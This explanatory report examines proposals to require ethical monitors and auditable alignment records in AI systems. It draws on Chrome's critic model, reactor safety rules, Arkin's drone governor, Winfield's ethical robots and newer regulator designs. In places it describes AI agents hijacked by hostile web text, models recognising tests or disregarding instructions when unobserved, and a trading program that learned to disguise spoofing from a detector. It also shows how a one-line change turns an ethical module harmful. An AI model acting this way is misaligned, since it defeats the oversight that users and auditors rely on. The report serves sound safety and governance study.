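# Requiring AI systems to carry internal ethical monitors and keep alignment records open to auditors

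## What the proposals ask for and the safety rules they copy

Proposals to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often borrow from the rules for aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants. One borrowed duty would require developers to fit an AI system with an internal ethical monitor, a component built into or attached to the system that checks its proposed or actual conduct against rules and can flag or block it. Another would require developers to keep alignment records and open them to outside auditors. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers, its users and the law intend. An alignment record is any retained evidence of this, such as a log (an automatic, time-stamped record of events), the reasoning text that some models write before answering, a file of monitor alerts, a set of test results or a risk report. Most proposals would apply to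 frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

Google's Chrome browser uses one AI model to check the actions proposed by another. A user can ask Chrome's AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions, to find a T-shirt and put it in a shopping basket. A planning model reads the shop's pages and proposes each click. But a page may contain text written to hijack the agent, perhaps in a customer review, and make it send money or private data to a stranger. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's safeguard, a second model called the User Alignment Critic, which checks each action after the planner chooses it and before the browser carries it out. The critic receives only a description of the action, never the raw web page, so the hostile text cannot reach it directly. If the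 action does not serve the user's stated goal, the critic vetoes it and the planner tries again. After repeated failures, the planner can hand control back to the user.

The agent also lists its steps in a work log that the user can watch, and it is meant to stop and ask permission before making a purchase. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Chrome was also tagging the pages the agent had opened in the background, so the browsing history showed which visits were the agent's.

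The critic serves as a monitor and the work log as a record, but Google built both voluntarily, and the log is meant for the user. A legal duty would add an outside auditor, who might ask months later what the critic had vetoed, what it had let through, and whether anyone had switched it off.

### The pattern in reactors and chemical plants

In a chemical works, one system keeps a vessel's temperature in the normal range, and a second acts only to cut the feed if the temperature crosses a set limit. The safety tradition rests on keeping the two systems separate. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises that protective systems should be sufficiently independent of control systems, and that where the two share anything, such as a power supply, a cable route or a maintenance crew, the operator should work out which single fault could disable both. American reactor rules follow the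 same principle. *Criteria for Safety Systems* (1996), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists them: no single failure in the control system may defeat the protection system, the protection system must fail into a safe state when it loses power, and its duplicate channels should, where practical, work on different principles.

Engineers then quantify how reliable the protection is. For equipment that rarely has to act, they use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the equipment fails to act when the plant needs it. A dead sensor in such a system can go unnoticed for a year, so HSE ties this probability to the frequency of proof tests, which are deliberate trials that should reproduce the conditions of a real emergency as closely as possible. Engineers also count people as part of the system. If safety depends on an operator answering an alarm,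 HSE typically assumes that the operator fails to act correctly one time in ten.

*10 CFR 50 App A*, the reactor design criteria in the US federal code, requires the licensee to keep, for the life of the plant, appropriate records of how it designed, built and tested safety equipment. HSE also wants plants to record and review every override, meaning each time someone deliberately disables a protection.

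Finally, someone other than the maker has to approve the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) treats the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what happens when regulators rely too heavily on a manufacturer's own certification, or formal statement, that its product meets a set standard.

The nuclear version of this pattern is changing. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that in July 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed 553 pages of changes to its licensing rules, and that its chairman spoke of removing "unnecessary conservatism". The commission has also finalised a separate rule that lets applicants reuse test data from government reactor programmes. It insisted that it would still review every application independently, but FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants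 to reuse DOE, DOD data* also reports that the agency is losing its most experienced staff. An outside approver needs to keep skilled staff to do its job well, and AI regulators would have to hire from a much smaller pool.

Chrome's critic partly follows this pattern. Google isolated it from the web page, the most likely source of trouble, but the critic and the planner both come from Google's Gemini family, so a shared blind spot could let a bad action past both. HSE warns about the same problem in plant computers, where identical processors that cross-check each other remain extremely vulnerable to a shared fault. Google also approves its own work, although it pays outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach.

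### What changes when the machine has learned its job

The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* notes that conventional assurance assumes a designer who can explain every aspect of the design. Engineers choose a trained model's data and training method, but the model develops its own way of doing the task, and its faults develop in the same process. An inspector can trace a faulty valve to a drawing or a batch of steel, but there may be no drawing to consult for a model's faulty judgement. The FAA also separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed once in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use, because evidence gathered before release is a much weaker guide to the latter. It holds the designer responsible in either case, and adding a monitor would not change that.

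The other difficulty is defining the rule the monitor should enforce. A hazard study can justify a numerical temperature limit, but "serve the user's goal" is not a number, and "behave ethically" is even harder to express as one. In *Ethics-Based Auditing to Develop Trustworthy AI*, Mökander and Floridi (2021) list sixteen constraints on auditing AI against ethical principles, including that people disagree about the principles and that the values behind them conflict. They argue that choosing between incompatible definitions of fairness is a political question, and that an audit can at most reach a resolution that someone can defend in public. A monitor cannot check a general-purpose system against a complete specification of correct conduct, because none exists.

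The engineering analogy still holds in part, because exact rules can govern some conduct. Chrome keeps a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and the agent must ask permission before it visits one. An inspector can test that check much as one tests a valve, by sending the agent to a listed site and seeing whether it stops. The analogy weakens as rules depend more on judgement, and the critic's check on whether an action serves the user's purpose depends almost entirely on judgement.

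Proof testing is also less reliable for AI systems. Mökander and Floridi note that tests may not predict how an AI system behaves in the real world. A harder problem is that an AI system, unlike a valve, might behave differently during an inspection. *Affirmative safety* (2024) points out that researchers already had evidence that AI systems can sometimes recognise a test.

### Four claims an inspector might want to verify

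"The system has an ethical monitor" can mean several things, and they differ greatly in how hard they are to establish. In rising order of difficulty:

1. The component exists, in the version of the system that people actually use.
2. It was running at the time in question, and nobody had bypassed it.
3. It detects what it is meant to detect.
4. The system is therefore safe.

An inspector with access to the code and deployment settings can determine within a week, and perhaps in an afternoon, whether a monitor exists. To determine whether it was running in the past, the inspector has to rely on records, which are usually stored on the developer's own machines.

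To measure how well a monitor detects bad conduct, someone has to test it on examples of bad and acceptable conduct and count what it flags. The detection rate is the share of bad conduct that the monitor flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable conduct that it flags by mistake. Neither means much alone, since a monitor that flags everything has a perfect detection rate, and both depend on the examples chosen. Google runs a version of this experiment on Chrome, using automated systems that generate hostile websites and measure how often the attacks succeed. Parker does not give the success rate, which an outsider would need, along with the list of attacks, to judge the critic.

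Even a monitor with a good detection rate can let many dangerous actions through. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of them and passes each one to a human reviewer who, like HSE's typical operator, fails to act one time in ten. Together they stop 0.95 × 0.9 of the dangerous actions, or about 86 per cent. About one in seven gets through, although the monitor misses only one in twenty. If false alarms overwhelm the reviewer, more get through. The calculation also covers only the dangers that someone thought to include. It would leave out theft of the model by an outsider, for instance.

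Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error when an assessor treats one part as if it stood for the whole, such as by concluding that a system is safe because one component is sound. They also distinguish verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a system or an organisation. Verification can establish whether a monitor exists and operates. Establishing whether it detects what it should requires evaluation, and establishing safety requires a judgement about the entire organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions.

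How far an auditor has to take the company's word affects all four claims. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to describe this, ranging from heavy reliance on what the company provides to being able to rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026, they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible. On that assessment, an auditor can report that a developer's logs show a monitor running all year, but cannot yet rule out that the developer doctored the logs.

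### Did the company follow its plan, and was the plan any good?

An outside audit can check compliance, meaning whether a company did what a law or its own published plan requires, or adequacy, meaning whether the plan, if followed, keeps risk acceptably low. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction for safety frameworks, the documents in which frontier developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025. If a framework promises that a monitor will screen a tenth of an agent's actions, and it does, the company passes a compliance audit. The compliance auditor has no mandate to judge whether a tenth is enough, which is a question of adequacy.

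Compliance audits still have uses. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from management. They also note that audits cost money, can create a false sense of security, and carry the risk of giving outsiders access. In one case from another industry, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access Capital One's banking data.

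How much an audit can establish also depends on how deep it goes. In the cheapest version that Homewood and colleagues outline, an accounting firm reads public documents and organisation charts, and the company announces that a review took place. Such a review could barely establish that a monitor exists. The reviewer examines technical sources, such as the code and the monitoring systems themselves, only in their most thorough version.

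### Affirmative safety

An adequacy audit needs a standard for "acceptably low" risk. *Affirmative safety* would have regulators name the categories of risk and set a ceiling for each. A company would have to show that its activities stay below every ceiling before it could proceed, so it could not go ahead if the evidence were too thin to tell. The paper's illustrative ceilings include 1 in 100,000 for loss of human control over AI and 1 in 1,000 for a sudden economic shock. It takes this approach from fields such as nuclear power, where a reactor's designer must show that core damage is expected less than once in 10,000 years. The paper gives no time period for the AI figures, so it is unclear whether a company would have to meet them per year, per model or once and for all.

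The evidence could come from a model's outputs, its internal workings or the way its developer trained it. In one proposed test, which bears directly on monitors, testers prepare a hundred models that behave identically on a chosen set of inputs, and train an unknown number of them to disregard instructions whenever the overseer seems inattentive. The developer must identify the deceptive models using only their internals. A company that passed would have good evidence that its monitor can detect deception, at least of the kinds the testers had planted. In 2024, though, the paper could not cite any research on model internals that meaningfully strengthened a case for safety.

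The main argument for placing the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer knows the most about the system, and that the absence of an accident proves little when the accident in question is rare and enormous. The paper quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the Challenger space shuttle, whose seals had eroded on earlier flights without disaster. Engineers did not understand the erosion, and Feynman argued that earlier luck did not guarantee the next launch would be safe. A regulator who had to prove danger first would need information that the company holds, and for some catastrophes the proof would arrive too late.

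The main argument against these proposals is that requiring proof of safety in advance amounts to licensing, which governments are not equipped to run. In *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) point out that licensing needs an agency, criteria and agreed tests, while fewer than 1 per cent of new AI PhDs were going into government. They expect the cost to fall hardest on small firms and to entrench large ones, several of which had supported licensing. They also warn that audits can become a formality when the standards are malleable and the company pays the auditor. Some of this is dated because the field of outside evaluators has grown, but Brundage and colleagues still called its standards nascent in January 2026.

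Both camps think that nobody outside the companies knows enough about the risks, but they disagree about what to do in the meantime. Supporters of affirmative safety treat a developer's inability to show that risk is low as the reason to hold back. Guha and colleagues want governments to learn more first, by requiring reports of harmful incidents and supervising private auditors. Requiring developers to fit a monitor and keep records is less demanding than affirmative safety, since a developer could do both and still be unable to show that its system is safe. These requirements would help either camp, because safety cases and incident reports both need evidence of past conduct.

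## Ethical governors, from a military prototype to proposals of 2026

Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan of the Georgia Institute of Technology designed an internal monitor for armed drones, and records to go with it. In 2009, with funding from the US Army, they demonstrated the monitor in simulation. They called it an "ethical governor" after the mechanical governor on James Watt's steam engine, which keeps the engine running within set bounds. It is a "bolt-on" component between the software that controls the robot's behaviour and the actuators, the parts that move the robot and release its weapons. The controller can propose an attack, but the proposal reaches the weapons only if the governor approves it.

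### How the governor reaches a decision

The governor works from a list of constraints. Each constraint has a type (prohibition or obligation), an origin (the laws of war, or the rules of engagement that commanders issue for one mission), a flag showing whether it is active, a short and a long description in plain language, and a classification that determines when the governor applies it. It also has a logical form, which is the statement the software evaluates. The governor keeps the laws of war in a long-term store and the mission's rules of engagement in a short-term store. Two people must authorise any change to the long-term store.

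A separate process turns sensor readings, map data and mission details into simple assertions, such as "target is within kill zone". The governor then checks the constraints against the assertions, and it permits an attack only if three conditions hold:

1. Every active prohibition is false.
2. At least one active obligation is true.
3. The expected collateral damage is within the limit for that target.

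Under the second condition, even if no rule forbids an attack, the governor keeps the drone from firing unless a mission rule requires it.

The limit in the third condition comes from a table that sets how much collateral damage the governor allows at each level of military necessity, from 1 to 5. It allows none at level 1, low damage at level 2, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. The designers called these values purely hypothetical. To apply them, the software starts with the most effective weapon on board and searches for a release position that breaks no prohibition and does the least harm. If the harm is still above the limit, it tries the next most effective weapon. If no weapon is acceptable, it blocks the attack.

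When the governor blocks an attack, the drone resumes its mission. The governor also reports which constraint prevented the attack to the planning software and the operator, leaving a small alignment record of what the controller proposed and why it was blocked.

In one simulated test, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered at a funeral in a cemetery, inside an authorised kill zone. For the demonstration, the controller is set to attack any enemy it identifies, so it proposes to fire. The evidence process produces four assertions: the target is in the kill zone, the drone has identified it, it is a gathering of soldiers, and it is close to a cultural landmark. One prohibition has the logical form "target identified AND target near cultural landmark". Both parts are true, so the prohibition applies and the first condition fails. The governor blocks the attack without checking whether any obligation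 applies.

In a second test, the drone finds an enemy convoy with a hospital on one side, a crowded apartment building on another and an occupied taxi nearby. No prohibition rules out every attack, and the obligation "enemy convoys must be engaged" applies. The software finds a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. The necessity level is 2, which allows low collateral damage, so the governor permits the strike.

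The drone carried a bomb and a Hellfire missile. In the prototype's invented weapon data, the bomb endangers civilians within 2,000 feet and the missile within 20 feet, but the bomb has a 90 per cent chance of stopping such a convoy and the missile only 20 per cent. The software therefore tries the bomb first and stops searching once it finds an acceptable position. It minimises harm for the weapon it has chosen but never compares the harm from the two weapons. One can object to this design, but anyone who reads the algorithm can find it.

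### Recording who authorised what

The governor controls whether a weapon may fire but does not assign responsibility for the result. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan describe a companion program called the responsibility advisor, which requires named people to accept responsibility before a mission begins. The operator enters a name, a military ID number and the date of their last training, and a server checks them. The operator then chooses a mission that a commander has already approved and accepts its obligations to use force one at a time, with relevant cases from the news shown alongside. Next, the program shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Finally, the operator types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

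The advisor also handles overrides. An operator can stop the drone from firing immediately and alone. To make it fire against the governor's verdict, two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, must each enter a code after the operator has read and ticked off every rule the attack would break. The system then logs the override and notifies US military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues think it may be wise to leave out this second kind of override, so that the system can err only on the side of not firing.

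The operator's override looks dangerous because it works as an "exclusive or", reversing whatever the governor has decided. If the governor changed its verdict from "fire" to "do not fire" a moment before an operator pressed stop, a careless implementation would reverse the new verdict and release the weapon, unless the two-person check caught it. Separate commands for stopping and firing would remove the problem.

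These records would be unusually useful to an auditor because they would show who accepted which rules and who set them aside. Unlike the ethical black box, a later idea for a flight recorder for robots, they cover the people involved rather than the machine. But the evidence that the advisor works is thin. Arkin and colleagues had built only part of it, and in their feasibility test an experimenter posed as a new user and worked through two missions. One was based on a real decision in 2006 not to bomb Taliban fighters at a funeral. The other came from video of a helicopter crew who were instructed to kill a wounded man. The advisor displayed the right rules both times. Later experiments would have to test whether operators who tick such boxes then obey the laws of war more often.

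### What if the robot misreads the scene?

All of this logic depends on the perception system classifying the situation correctly, which the governor's designers called a major assumption. If the drone's sensors and maps had missed the cemetery, the landmark assertion would never have appeared and the prohibition would have been false. With an obligation to attack in force and the expected harm within the limit, the governor would have permitted the strike, and its log would have shown every rule satisfied.

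The perception system attaches a degree of certainty to each classification, and the drone may not attack a target if that certainty falls below a threshold set before the mission. This is only a partial defence against misclassification, because the system can be confidently wrong.

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, accepts that telling combatants from noncombatants is a "daunting" unsolved problem, but argues that robots should be compared with human soldiers, who also misread situations. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, about 10 per cent reported mistreating noncombatants, and only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. A robot doesn't need to shoot first to protect itself, and it feels neither fear nor a desire for revenge. Arkin also suggests that robots fighting beside soldiers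 could report violations by anyone, which might deter some. The survey shows room for improvement, but it cannot show that a robot would do better, because that depends on whether it can tell combatants from noncombatants.

Other critics objected that autonomous weapons leave no one fairly responsible for war crimes. As Arkin and colleagues report his argument, the philosopher Robert Sparrow granted that robots might one day distinguish a war crime from a lawful attack. But he objected that someone must be responsible when a war crime occurs, and that it would be unjust to blame a commander for what an autonomous machine did. Better sensors would not resolve this objection. Peter Asaro raised a similar one. Arkin and colleagues reply that the problem is solvable if people explicitly accept responsibility at every step, which the advisor is meant to have them do.

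The reply works for some failures. If an operator overrides a prohibition, the record shows whom to hold responsible. The reply works less well if the perception system mistakes a funeral for a military camp, because the operator who signed agreed to answer for the mission but may have been unable to prevent the mistake. Andreas Matthias had made a related point about learning machines, whose behaviour their operators can no longer predict. Arkin and colleagues responded by excluding machine learning that produces no readable rules from the ethical components, and by requiring the system to show operators any change in its constraints before a new mission. These measures cover the governor's rules but not how the robot recognises what it sees.

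### Robots that simulate the consequences

Alan Winfield of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory took a different approach, in which the robot simulates each action it could take and rates the likely result. *Towards an Ethical Robot*, by Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), calls the part that does this a consequence engine. They built one for a small wheeled robot. Every half second, the engine simulated about thirty possible moves ten seconds ahead and estimated the danger to the robot and to a second robot that stood in for a human.

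In their worked example, a robot and a human are both heading towards a hole, and danger is rated from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). If the robot stands still or turns left, it scores 0 and the human, who falls in, scores 10. If it goes straight ahead, both score 10. If it turns right, it bumps into the human at low speed before she reaches the hole, and both score 4. A robot that protected only itself would stand still or turn left. Under the ethical rule, the robot chooses the least dangerous outcome for the human whenever its choice makes a difference to her, so it turns right.

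The trials used real robots and a virtual hole. The robot avoided the hole in every run of the first trial and headed off the "human" in every run of the second, but Winfield and colleagues do not state how many runs those trials had. In a third trial, they added a second "human", also heading for the hole, and deliberately gave the robot no rule for choosing between the two. In 33 runs, the robot rescued one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times (Winfield, 2014, *On internal models, part 2*).

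The robot had time to rescue at least one "human". In the failed runs it started towards one, switched to the other and lost the seconds it needed. Winfield calls this dithering. The ethical rule was sound, but the engine reconsidered the choice twice a second and nothing made it keep to a decision. Checking each decision separately against the rule would probably not have revealed the problem.

These robots did not have to solve the perception problem either. Cameras around the arena tracked every robot, the experimenters supplied the position of the hole, and the simulation ran on a laptop. Like Arkin's governor, the method depends on adequate sensing. The electronics magazine Elektor quotes Winfield as saying that it works "providing the robot can sense the world sufficiently well".

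Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) applied the idea to humanoid robots in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, calling the module an Ethical Layer. In four experiments, each with five plotted trials, the robot avoided danger when nothing else was at stake, obeyed an order that put it in danger, moved towards danger to stop a "human", and postponed an order so that it could stop the "human". The layer now overrode the robot's current target only if the best option beat the next best by a set margin, which reduced needless switching.

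They also argue for keeping ethics in a separate layer because engineers can then examine it independently of the rest of the robot. Winfield had already done this with Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015). They built a formal model of a consequence engine and used model checking, a method that searches the states a model can reach for violations of a stated property. They verified that the engine selects actions that keep humans out of harm's way when it can. The work took the ethical priorities as given, so it showed that the engine follows them but not that they are the right ones. A compliance audit differs from an adequacy audit in much the same way.

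### Turning the module to harmful ends

A year before that paper, the same two researchers had shown how easily someone could turn an Ethical Layer against the people it was meant to protect. Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, set up a simple game with two buttons on the floor, one right and one wrong. The robot knew which was which, and a second robot playing the human did not. The Ethical Layer predicted where each of them would end up after each possible action, and gave each a score:

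q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

Here d is the predicted distance from the wrong button, in metres. Someone standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away scores more than 0.99. The layer then picks the action with the highest total score, and a single line of code determines what counts towards the total:

- For the ethical robot, the total is the human's score. When the human headed for the wrong button, the robot pointed to the right one.
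- For the competitive robot, the total is the robot's own score. It went to the right button itself, whatever the human did.
- For the aggressive robot, the total is the human's score with a minus sign in front. When the human headed for the right button, the robot pointed to the wrong one.

The paper shows three repetitions of each experiment, which is far too few to measure how reliable the behaviour is. But they are enough to illustrate that a robot would need the same predictions to harm someone as to help them, namely what the person will do and what would be good for them.

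The 2016 version of the paper concluded that engineering alone could not prevent misuse and that legislation would have to. In the version published under the same title, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) go further and doubt whether anyone should build ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. They name three risks. A manufacturer might secretly add behaviour that exploits customers, and they cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. A user or support engineer might change the ethical settings, by mistake or on purpose. Worst, a hacker might alter the settings of an entire fleet of cars.

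Vanderelst and Winfield argue that an explicitly ethical robot is easier to turn into a weapon because a small number of rules control its behaviour. Putting the rules in one place makes them easier to inspect, as they argued in 2017, but also easier to attack. An obvious objection is that an attacker can sabotage any safety device, and that someone who wants a harmful robot can write one from scratch. Vanderelst and Winfield accept that hackers threaten ordinary driverless cars too.

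How much the argument matters for a legal duty depends on what the monitor is allowed to do. The Ethical Layer can choose actions and impose them on the robot, so reversing it produces a robot that seeks out harm. Arkin's governor mostly approves or rejects attacks that another component has proposed. Reversing its verdicts would still be dangerous, because it would let forbidden attacks through, but it would not produce new plans to harm people. The same applies to Google's critic in Chrome. On this argument, a law requiring a monitor would do better to specify one that can only veto.

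The helpful robot and the aggressive one run almost identical code, so an inspector who checked only that an ethical module was present would pass both.

Vanderelst and Winfield also changed their view of what should happen when a robot fails to authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server. In 2016 they said the failure should disable the robot, but in 2018 they said it should disable only the ethics and let the robot keep running. The 2018 approach might be safer for a household robot with ordinary collision avoidance, but it would leave an armed drone with working weapons and no governor. This is the opposite of the reactor rule that a protection system must fail into a safe state.

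### Programs that watch other programs

Arkin's team could keep opaque learning out of the governor, but many AI systems keep learning while in use. In 2016 the sociologist Amitai Etzioni and his son Oren, a computer scientist, argued in *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* that only other AI programs could supervise such systems. A driverless car might observe that human drivers often break the speed limit and learn to do the same. No human could follow such changes as they happen, so the car should carry a second program to track them.

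They called these programs "AI Guardians" and described several kinds, including the monitor in the car. An interrogator would investigate why a company's drones kept crashing, and an auditor would review the advice of a hospital's treatment software. An enforcer might warn a military contractor about repeated hacking and, if the contractor ignored the warnings, suspend its security clearance. *Keeping AI Legal*, a related article by Etzioni and Etzioni, likewise argues that human auditors, inspectors and police cannot keep AI within the law without AI programs to help them.

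One objection is that the guardian would need to be at least as clever as the system it guards. The Etzionis reply that a household circuit breaker is reliable even though it is far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison suits the speeding car quite well, since speed, like electric current, can be measured against a limit. It is less convincing for the hospital auditor, because no single measurement can show whether a dying patient is being treated well.

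Another of the Etzionis' proposed guardians, an "ethics bot", would infer its owner's values from the owner's behaviour and pass them on to the owner's machines. If someone always bought the cheapest goods, the bot would set their shopping program to ignore how suppliers treat their workers. The program would then be no more ethical than its owner, and an outside auditor could check it only against the owner's preferences, not a public standard. The Etzionis limit ethics bots to choices that the law leaves to individuals, and want other guardians to enforce the law. They also want people to have the final say and every system to have an off switch. Their 2016 article calls for research and offers no design to test.

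### A regulator's module beside every model

Newer proposals keep the built-in overseer and add outside regulators and auditors. *Governable AI* (2025) stays closest to Arkin. It proposes a rule-enforcement module outside the AI system. The module would be fully deterministic, always giving the same verdict on the same input, and engineers could formally verify it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a secure platform underneath would prevent even a superintelligent system from bypassing or tampering with the module. Governance experts would write the rules and engineers would build the enforcement. A proof that the enforcement works would be valuable, but it wouldn't show that the rules capture what people want or that the module receives an accurate account of what the AI is doing.

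Three other designs rely more on software that makes judgements. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes one for AI in finance. *The Sentinel System* (2026) proposes a global supervisory layer for advanced AI of any kind. *Governing at Machine Speed* (Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi, 2026) proposes the Adaptive Governance Intelligence Layer (AGIL) for companies that use AI.

| Design | What it would enforce | What it would log | Who would run it | Testing |
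|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurshan and colleagues | Limits on a model's performance, fairness and security | Every intervention | The firm runs the modules beside its models; regulators and independent auditors run outer layers | None of the full design; earlier simulations of some parts |
| *The Sentinel System* | Ethical and legal rules, with a kill switch | Cryptographic audit records | A neutral layer independent of the supervised system | Controlled experiments, reported in May 2026 |
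| Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi | Company policy and applicable law | Every interaction it finds, risk score, decision and policy change | The company using the AI | No prototype |

The finance design has four layers. A self-regulation module beside each model monitors it for falling performance, biased outputs and attacks, and can slow or quarantine it within milliseconds. The module records each intervention in a log that nobody can alter. The firm collects signals from thousands of these modules and can trip a "circuit breaker" if several models go wrong together. Regulators compare data across firms to find problems that no single firm could see, such as collusion. Independent auditors run their own modules to check the evidence.

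Kurshan and colleagues illustrate the design with spoofing, in which a trader places orders they do not intend to complete, to move the price. In earlier simulations, a trading program whose only goal was profit discovered spoofing by itself. Another learned to spoof and to disguise it as legitimate trading. When researchers set a detector against the second program, the program eventually had to trade honestly to avoid detection. This is encouraging evidence for such detectors, at least in a simulated market. In their abstract, Kurshan and colleagues describe the layered controls as quarantining harmful behaviour in real time, but their case study only suggests where in the four layers such detectors might go.

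The logs are supposed to let regulators reconstruct events, but the firm's system gives regulators and auditors anonymised, combined figures. These might show that spoofing is spreading across a market, but an auditor would need the detailed log to find out why one firm's module let one trade through. Regulators could also send compulsory new rules straight to every firm's modules. This would fix a dangerous gap quickly, but it would also give an attacker a single route into many firms, which is a version of Vanderelst and Winfield's hacked fleet. The design is meant to limit this risk by varying the modules and spreading control among several bodies, much as reactor designers vary their protection channels.

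Sentinel would put the monitor outside the developer's control. The January 2026 proposal combines inspection of a system's behaviour, audit records, legal certification and an external kill switch in one infrastructure, but reports no experimental results. A follow-up in May, *The Sentinel System: A First Operational Architecture*, describes a working layer that gives each proposed action a risk level and then allows, modifies or blocks it. In controlled experiments, a version that evaluated each action separately classified single actions correctly but missed behaviour that grew worse step by step. A version that took the whole sequence into account detected the escalation early.

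To see why, suppose a monitor blocks any action with a risk score of 5 or more, and an agent takes four actions that score 2, 2, 3 and 3, all of which pass. A monitor that adds up the scores and steps in at 10 would stop the fourth. But a long, harmless session may also reach 10, so the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. The failures of Winfield's dithering robot also showed up only over a sequence of decisions. Monitors for language models read what a model writes or does, and experiments on them measure false-alarm and detection rates directly.

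Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi begin their case for AGIL with a security firm's report of an AI-assisted attack that moved through a network in 27 seconds, too quickly for a person to read an alert and respond. They also cite a 2026 survey in which half of the organisations could not produce a complete record of AI access within one business day. AGIL would find the AI tools in use at a company, including those that staff had adopted without permission, and score each interaction for risk. It would then permit, modify or deny the interaction, or pass it to a human, normally in under a tenth of a second. It would also record every decision in a hash-chained log, which would serve as the company's audit evidence. Each entry would contain a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that later changes are detectable.

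Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi say that nobody has built a prototype. Instead, they work through three real incidents and ask whether the design could have stopped them. In one, an AI agent at Meta posted unsolicited advice on an internal forum, which set off a chain of events that gave engineers access to systems they had no permission to see. They estimate that AGIL would have blocked the post in less than a second. That assumes someone had already written a rule that put such posts outside the agent's permitted scope. If the rule had allowed the agent to post on the forum, the gateway might well have let the advice through and logged it as permitted.

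The plan is to introduce AGIL in stages. For the first three months it would only observe. For the next three it would record what it would have blocked, without blocking anything. After that, it would start to enforce its decisions, beginning with high-risk systems. Gradual introduction is sensible, because a badly tuned monitor could stop a good deal of legitimate work. But it also means a company could truthfully tell an auditor that its monitor is installed, running and producing a full log before the monitor can stop any action.

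AGIL's top layer differs most from Arkin's governor. It would use machine learning to search the log for rules that raise too many false alarms or that people routinely get around, and recommend changes. Authorised people would still set the policies and thresholds, and the log would record each change and who approved it. But a rule that people routinely get around might be either a bad rule or the one most needed. Arkin's design required two people to approve any change to the laws of war in its long-term store, and AGIL's reviewers would need to be similarly careful before accepting a recommendation to relax a rule.

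## The ethical black box, a flight recorder for robots

Alan Winfield, who built the robots that simulate consequences, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, proposed in *The case for an ethical black box* (2017) that all robots and autonomous systems should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would continuously store sensor readings and data on the machine's internal state. Its sole purpose would be to keep records, whereas an ethical governor decides what a robot may do and any record it leaves is a by-product. Winfield and Jirotka considered the recorder critical to finding out how and why a robot caused an accident, and so to establishing who was accountable. They also doubted that the public would trust robots without one.

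*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) calls the box ethical because it would be unethical not to have one, not because it contains ethical rules. The paper focuses on social robots, its term for robots that work among people. A factory robot usually works inside a safety cage and has trained operators, but a care robot works beside a frail person who may have had no more preparation than for using a vacuum cleaner. The paper argues that accidents are therefore inevitable, and that running such robots with no means of investigating accidents would be as irresponsible as running airlines that way.

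Winfield (2017) wrote in *the infrastructure of life 2* that it should be illegal to operate an autonomous system without a recorder. UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* says the requirement should cover all robots and some AIs.

The case for an ethical black box is easier to make for a care robot than for a toy. Both raise a privacy problem, because a recorder that stores sound and pictures in someone's home also records the person who lives there. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) acknowledges that researchers still had to work out what the box should record, how often, for how long, and how to keep the data private.

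### What the draft standard would record

Winfield wrote an early version for the e-puck, a small wheeled robot, and described it in Robohub's *Back to Robot Coding part 2* (2021). It logged two motors, eight infrared sensors, the battery level and a code for what the robot had decided to do. An entry such as 2, 40, "avoid obstacle right" would mean the robot chose to turn left by 40 degrees to avoid something on its right. Data flowed only from the robot to the recorder. Someone who hacked a strictly one-way recorder could falsify the robot's history but could not steer the robot, which hacking an Ethical Layer would allow.

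Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the idea into version 0.1 of an open standard, one that anybody may read and use without paying. One record identifies the robot, its maker and a responsible person. Another describes what is in the store. The rest hold operating data, which can include:

- readings from touch, infrared, temperature and motion sensors, with sound clips and camera stills
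- the position the software demanded of each motor, and the position the motor actually reached
- commands from the user and the robot's replies
- the robot's decisions, and its reasons for them

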